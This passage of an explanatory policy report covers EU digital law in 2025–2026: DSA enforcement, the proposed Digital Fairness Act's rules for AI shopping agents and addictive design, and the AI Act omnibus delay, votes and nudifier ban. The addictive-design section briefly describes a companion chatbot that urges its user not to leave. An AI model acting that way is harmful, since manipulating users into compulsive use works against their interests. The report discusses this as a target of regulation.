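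Supervision is also slow. The DSA sets no deadline for the Commission's investigations. The older investigation into X began in December 2023 and led to a first fine two years later, of €120 million for a misleading verification badge and transparency failures. Fines under the DSA have so far stayed well below the maximum, according to ZDFheute's *Digital Fairness Act gegen Online-Tricks*. But the law's reach is growing. ZDFheute reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT now falls under the strictest DSA rules, so the duty to assess risks also covers a chatbot that is not part of a social network.

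In March 2026 Cavazzini and Schwab jointly sponsored a resolution calling for faster action against large technology companies under the Digital Markets Act, the DSA's sister law, according to Table.Media's *DMA* (2026). After the 2024 elections she said that the EU had "produced historic legislation" in the previous term but that much remained to be done, according to Agence Europe's *Anna Cavazzini says that EU "produced historic legislation"*. That term included the DSA and the AI Act, but the interview also covered the Green Deal and competitiveness, so it is hard to read the phrase as a verdict on either law.

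### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, a year after Cavazzini welcomed the plan. The Act would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. It would ban companies from designing websites and apps in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. This should make redress easier, because consumers would not have to prove unfairness separately.

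Articles 26 and 27, on software that concludes contracts for consumers, deal most directly with AI. Busch explains in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that existing consumer law fits such software badly because it assumes that a human makes the purchase. It requires sellers to present information in a form that people with limited attention can absorb, and it requires buyers to expressly acknowledge that they are about to pay. It is unclear whether an AI agent can give that acknowledgement on someone's behalf.

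The proposal tries to keep the consumer in control. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a company that offers consumers such an agent would have to ask them, at first use, to choose one of three settings:

- the user confirms every contract
- the user confirms only some contracts, for example those above a certain price
- the agent concludes contracts entirely by itself.

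Users could change the setting at any time. The agent would have to show the price and the seller's identity before asking for approval. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so it may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. The third setting seems the most doubtful, since a user who has approved nothing will find out about a bad purchase only afterwards.

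Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that Article 17, on addictive design, also treats certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive use, alongside autoplay and endless scrolling. A companion chatbot that urges its user not to leave would be an obvious candidate. For adults, however, companies would mostly have to provide only a way to turn such features off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default but decided against it, partly because this would disrupt business models.

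Virkkunen defended the choice by saying that many adults like some of these features, such as the counters in language apps that show how many days in a row they have practised. Van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for Greens/EFA, told IMCO on 9 November that the off switch would become another silly cookie banner and that technology companies had asked for this solution (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, points out that 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred such features to be off by default. This is modest evidence of what the public wants, because people who answer Commission consultations usually have strong views already. But she is right that companies constantly test these features to keep people online and that most users never change a default setting.

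The proposal also places only limited restrictions on profiling. It would ban personalised prices only if they are likely to cause harm and the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Meineck (2026) objects in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that companies could still charge other people more because they look wealthy. Most personalised advertising would also stay legal. The German industry association Bitkom, by contrast, expects more bureaucracy without much better protection.

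Cavazzini had called for a law against addictive design and manipulation. The proposal addresses both, but it is unclear whether an off switch would satisfy her. The Commission also proposed changing how consumer authorities cooperate, a reform she had called long overdue. This would let the Commission itself investigate and punish some infringements that affect consumers across the EU, which could matter more than many of the individual bans. Alexandre de Streel of the think tank CERRE told ZDFheute that many consumer authorities lack money, staff and knowledge of AI, and that the EU should strengthen them first.

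Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and the law would not apply until a year after it enters into force. Most of the negotiations will take place after Cavazzini's current term as chair ends.

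## The delay and simplification of the AI Act in 2025 and 2026

The duties for high-risk AI systems, the core of the AI Act, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Parliament approved the AI omnibus less than seven weeks before that date. This law postponed the duties to December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cavazzini had voted for Parliament's negotiating position on the omnibus in March. She does not seem to have explained that vote or commented publicly on the delay.

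### From "no pause" to a proposed delay

Companies spent much of 2025 asking the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. On 4 July a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In September the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a pause while the EU assessed potential "drawbacks", as Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*.

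On 19 November the Commission proposed the delay it had ruled out in July. It said that member states had been slow to implement the Act and that companies needed time to adapt to complex rules, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

The Commission's best argument for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Harmonised standards turn a general duty, such as using suitable training data, into concrete steps and tests, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, lists missing standards, missing compliance tools and delays in naming national supervisors among the problems. Without standards, each company has to work out what the law requires, which is hardest for small firms. But the Act binds companies whether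 or not standards exist, so the Commission could also have kept the date and enforced the duties leniently at first.

The AI proposal was one of several "omnibus" packages, each of which amends existing EU laws to reduce the burden on companies. Cavazzini had criticised an earlier package, on sustainability, in February 2025, when she said in Greens/EFA's *Omnibus leak* that it was "an illusion" that dismantling sustainability laws would solve the economy's structural problems. She blamed competition from China, a lack of innovation, high energy prices and too little investment for these problems, and said the EU's due diligence law could not be the cause because it had not yet taken effect. She also wanted European laws to be "as unbureaucratic as possible".

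The argument about due diligence would also apply to the high-risk duties, which had not yet taken effect either. But Cavazzini was talking about a different law, and her later vote suggests that she did not object to every omnibus.

### Four votes in Parliament

Parliament's committees began by disputing which of them would lead, as they had in 2021. By 17 December they had confirmed IMCO and LIBE as joint leads, and Bertuzzi expected little substantive work before late January. Cavazzini had written to defend IMCO's claim in 2021, but her part in the second dispute is unclear.

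IMCO chose Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the conservative EPP, as its rapporteur, and LIBE chose the Irish liberal Michael McNamara. Kim van Sparrentak followed the law for Greens/EFA in IMCO and Markéta Gregorová in LIBE, according to Stieffatre in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. Cavazzini was not one of the negotiators. Brando Benifei, IMCO's rapporteur on the original Act, was now a shadow rapporteur for the social democrats.

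The two committees already had a joint working group on the Act's implementation, which Benifei co-chaired. In September 2025 he told IMCO that the group's latest meeting had covered enforcement powers and the code of practice for general-purpose models, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 29 September 2025* (2025). The group planned to discuss the omnibus in October. On 26 February 2026, IMCO heard the findings of a study on the Commission's wider digital package. The study called for scrutiny of several points, including enforcement and consumer rights, according to the European Parliament's *Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection*.

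Parliament then voted on the omnibus four times.

| Date in 2026 | Who voted, and on what | For | Against | Abstentions | Cavazzini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | IMCO and LIBE, on Parliament's position | 101 | 9 | 8 | Unclear |
| 26 March | Full Parliament, on its position | 569 | 45 | 23 | For |
| 2 June | IMCO and LIBE, on the deal with the Council | 93 | 4 | 15 | Unclear |
| 16 June | Full Parliament, on the deal | 423 | 57 | 174 | Unclear |

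The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) lists her vote on 26 March. In her group, 38 members voted for the position, seven voted against it and three abstained. Van Sparrentak, Gregorová and Sergey Lagodinsky also voted for it. The position combined the delay with the ban on "nudifier" systems, so members who voted for it did not necessarily support the delay. Members also knew that without a new law the duties would apply in August, whether or not preparations were complete.

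The negotiations with the Council nearly missed that deadline. A twelve-hour session at the end of April ended without a deal, which van Sparrentak blamed on "a German EPP coup together with the far right". Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) also accused Commissioner Henna Virkkunen of proposing a two-week break instead of acting as an honest broker. These accusations are one side's account of a closed meeting. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and IMCO and LIBE approved it on 2 June, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

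The omnibus received 146 fewer votes in June than in March. Most of the lost support was on the right. The three groups to the right of the EPP had voted almost unanimously for Parliament's position in March, but in June they accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that French liberals and socialists also largely abstained. Greens/EFA mostly supported the deal, with 35 votes for, two against and nine abstentions. Seven of its members did not vote, so the group's totals do not show whether or how Cavazzini voted.

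The Council adopted the law on 29 June, five weeks before the old deadline.

### What the omnibus changed

The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, and no later than these dates. Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Companies can plan around them, but the public will not get the protections sooner if the standards are finished early.

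Providers of AI that generates text, images or sound must mark its output in a machine-readable way. For systems already on the market by 2 August 2026, the Commission wanted to postpone this duty to February 2027 and Parliament only to November 2026. They settled on 2 December 2026.

Machinery makers got the largest exemption. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Parliament's March position would have allowed lighter AI Act duties for many products with their own safety laws, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys. But McNamara described the final deal as "a limited change on machinery products". The maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot now has to follow only the machinery rules, which must provide an equivalent level of health and safety.

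The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component for other products. AI that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. In a lift, the high-risk duties would apply to software that controls the brakes but probably not to software that saves electricity.

The Act already gave smaller firms some privileges, such as simpler technical documentation. The omnibus extends some of these to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but are still fairly small. The right-wing Patriots for Europe group wanted to go much further and let all these firms comply in a simplified way with parts of the rules on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping and conformity assessment. The European Parliament rejected this by 427 votes to 206, according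 to its *Résultats des votes* (2026).

Two other changes could improve supervision and reduce discrimination. The Commission's AI Office takes over more of the enforcement for certain systems based on general-purpose models. Companies may process personal data to find and correct bias in any AI system, if this is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards. A bank could use such data to check whether its scoring model treats ethnic minorities worse, which is hard to do without knowing applicants' ethnicity.

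The main new protection is the nudifier ban, which lawmakers added after the Grok affair. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, it covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. Providers may not sell such systems in the EU unless adequate technical safeguards prevent them from producing this material. The ban therefore applies to apps advertised for undressing people in photographs and to general image generators that lack working safeguards.

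The ban also applies to deployers, meaning those who use AI under their own authority, if they use it to make such images. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would probably fall under criminal law instead.

### A hiring system sold before the deadline

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a program in November 2027 that ranks job applicants, and a competitor sells a similar program to another chain in January 2028. The competitor has to meet all the high-risk duties, from risk management to the conformity assessment. The first company has to meet them for the program it has already sold only if the program's design changes significantly after 2 December 2027.

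The supermarket chain that bought early also avoids the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems, such as telling applicants that AI is used in decisions about them. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but a rejected applicant would have much less documentation to draw on.

Article 111 of the original Act already contained this exemption, with a cut-off date of 2 August 2026. Under the old timetable, the high-risk duties would have applied to both programs in the example. By moving the date, the omnibus also exempted systems sold in the following sixteen months. The original Act requires even exempt systems to comply by August 2030 if they are meant for public authorities, but sets no such deadline for those meant for private employers.

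Lagodinsky called this a loophole. Soares (2026) warns in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside the rules permanently. This is possible, but companies update most commercial software often, and a major redesign would eventually end the exemption. The bigger problem may be that the exemption encourages companies to sell systems early and then avoid improvements that count as significant.

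The Left and the conservative ECR group each tried to amend the exemption in March, but Parliament rejected both attempts. Cavazzini and most of her Greens/EFA group voted against The Left's amendment, while 12 members of the group supported it. Her vote does not show that she approved of the exemption, because Lagodinsky also voted against the amendment.

### Complaints from industry and digital rights groups

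Industry welcomed the delay but wanted further changes. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, speaking for makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software, asked lawmakers to pass the postponement quickly and leave the deeper reforms for a proper review. Lawmakers instead combined the postponement and the deeper reforms in one law. Machinery makers got their exemption, while medical technology companies got more time and perhaps some help from the narrower definition of a safety component.

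Euronews reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, also wanted the Commission's proposal to raise the threshold of computing power for treating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, and to change how the Act applies copyright rules outside the EU. Neither is among the main changes that Parliament announced in June. The German internet industry association eco said in *AI Omnibus Must Be the Starting Point for Genuine Relief* (2026) that Parliament had watered down relief that was already too modest. For the marking of AI-generated content, at least, Parliament did shorten the extra time companies would get.

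Digital rights groups opposed the delay and simplification altogether. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argued that the EU should have provided guidance, resources and enforcement rather than rewrite safeguards that had not yet started to apply. It urged Parliament and the Council to reject the deal, which it said weakened transparency and set a dangerous precedent. The adopted law does not address these objections. The fear of a precedent seems reasonable, given that the Commission went from ruling out a pause to proposing a delay in less than five months. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies will have good reason to expect another delay.

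EDRi's alternative would not have produced the missing standards by August. A short delay without the other changes would have dealt with that problem with less harm to the people the Act protects. The sixteen-month delay is harder to justify for a large company that could have complied without waiting for a standard.

### The law in December 2026

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot, took effect on 2 August 2026. The grace periods for the nudifier ban and for marking the output of older systems ended on 2 December. The main duties for hiring, credit scoring and the other listed high-risk uses are still a year away.

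Enforcement is now the more immediate problem. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission faces criticism within the EU for enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. Virkkunen has said the EU will keep enforcing its rules and pursue an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance.

IMCO has also dealt with American pressure on EU digital law. On 25 February 2026 it discussed US visa sanctions with one of their targets, the former commissioner Thierry Breton, according to the European Parliament's *Commission du marché intérieur et de la protection des consommateurs*. The sanctions also targeted campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The committee's discussion does not show what Cavazzini herself thought. The following month, she and Andreas Schwab called for faster enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, which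 is better evidence of her priorities, though it did not concern the AI Act.
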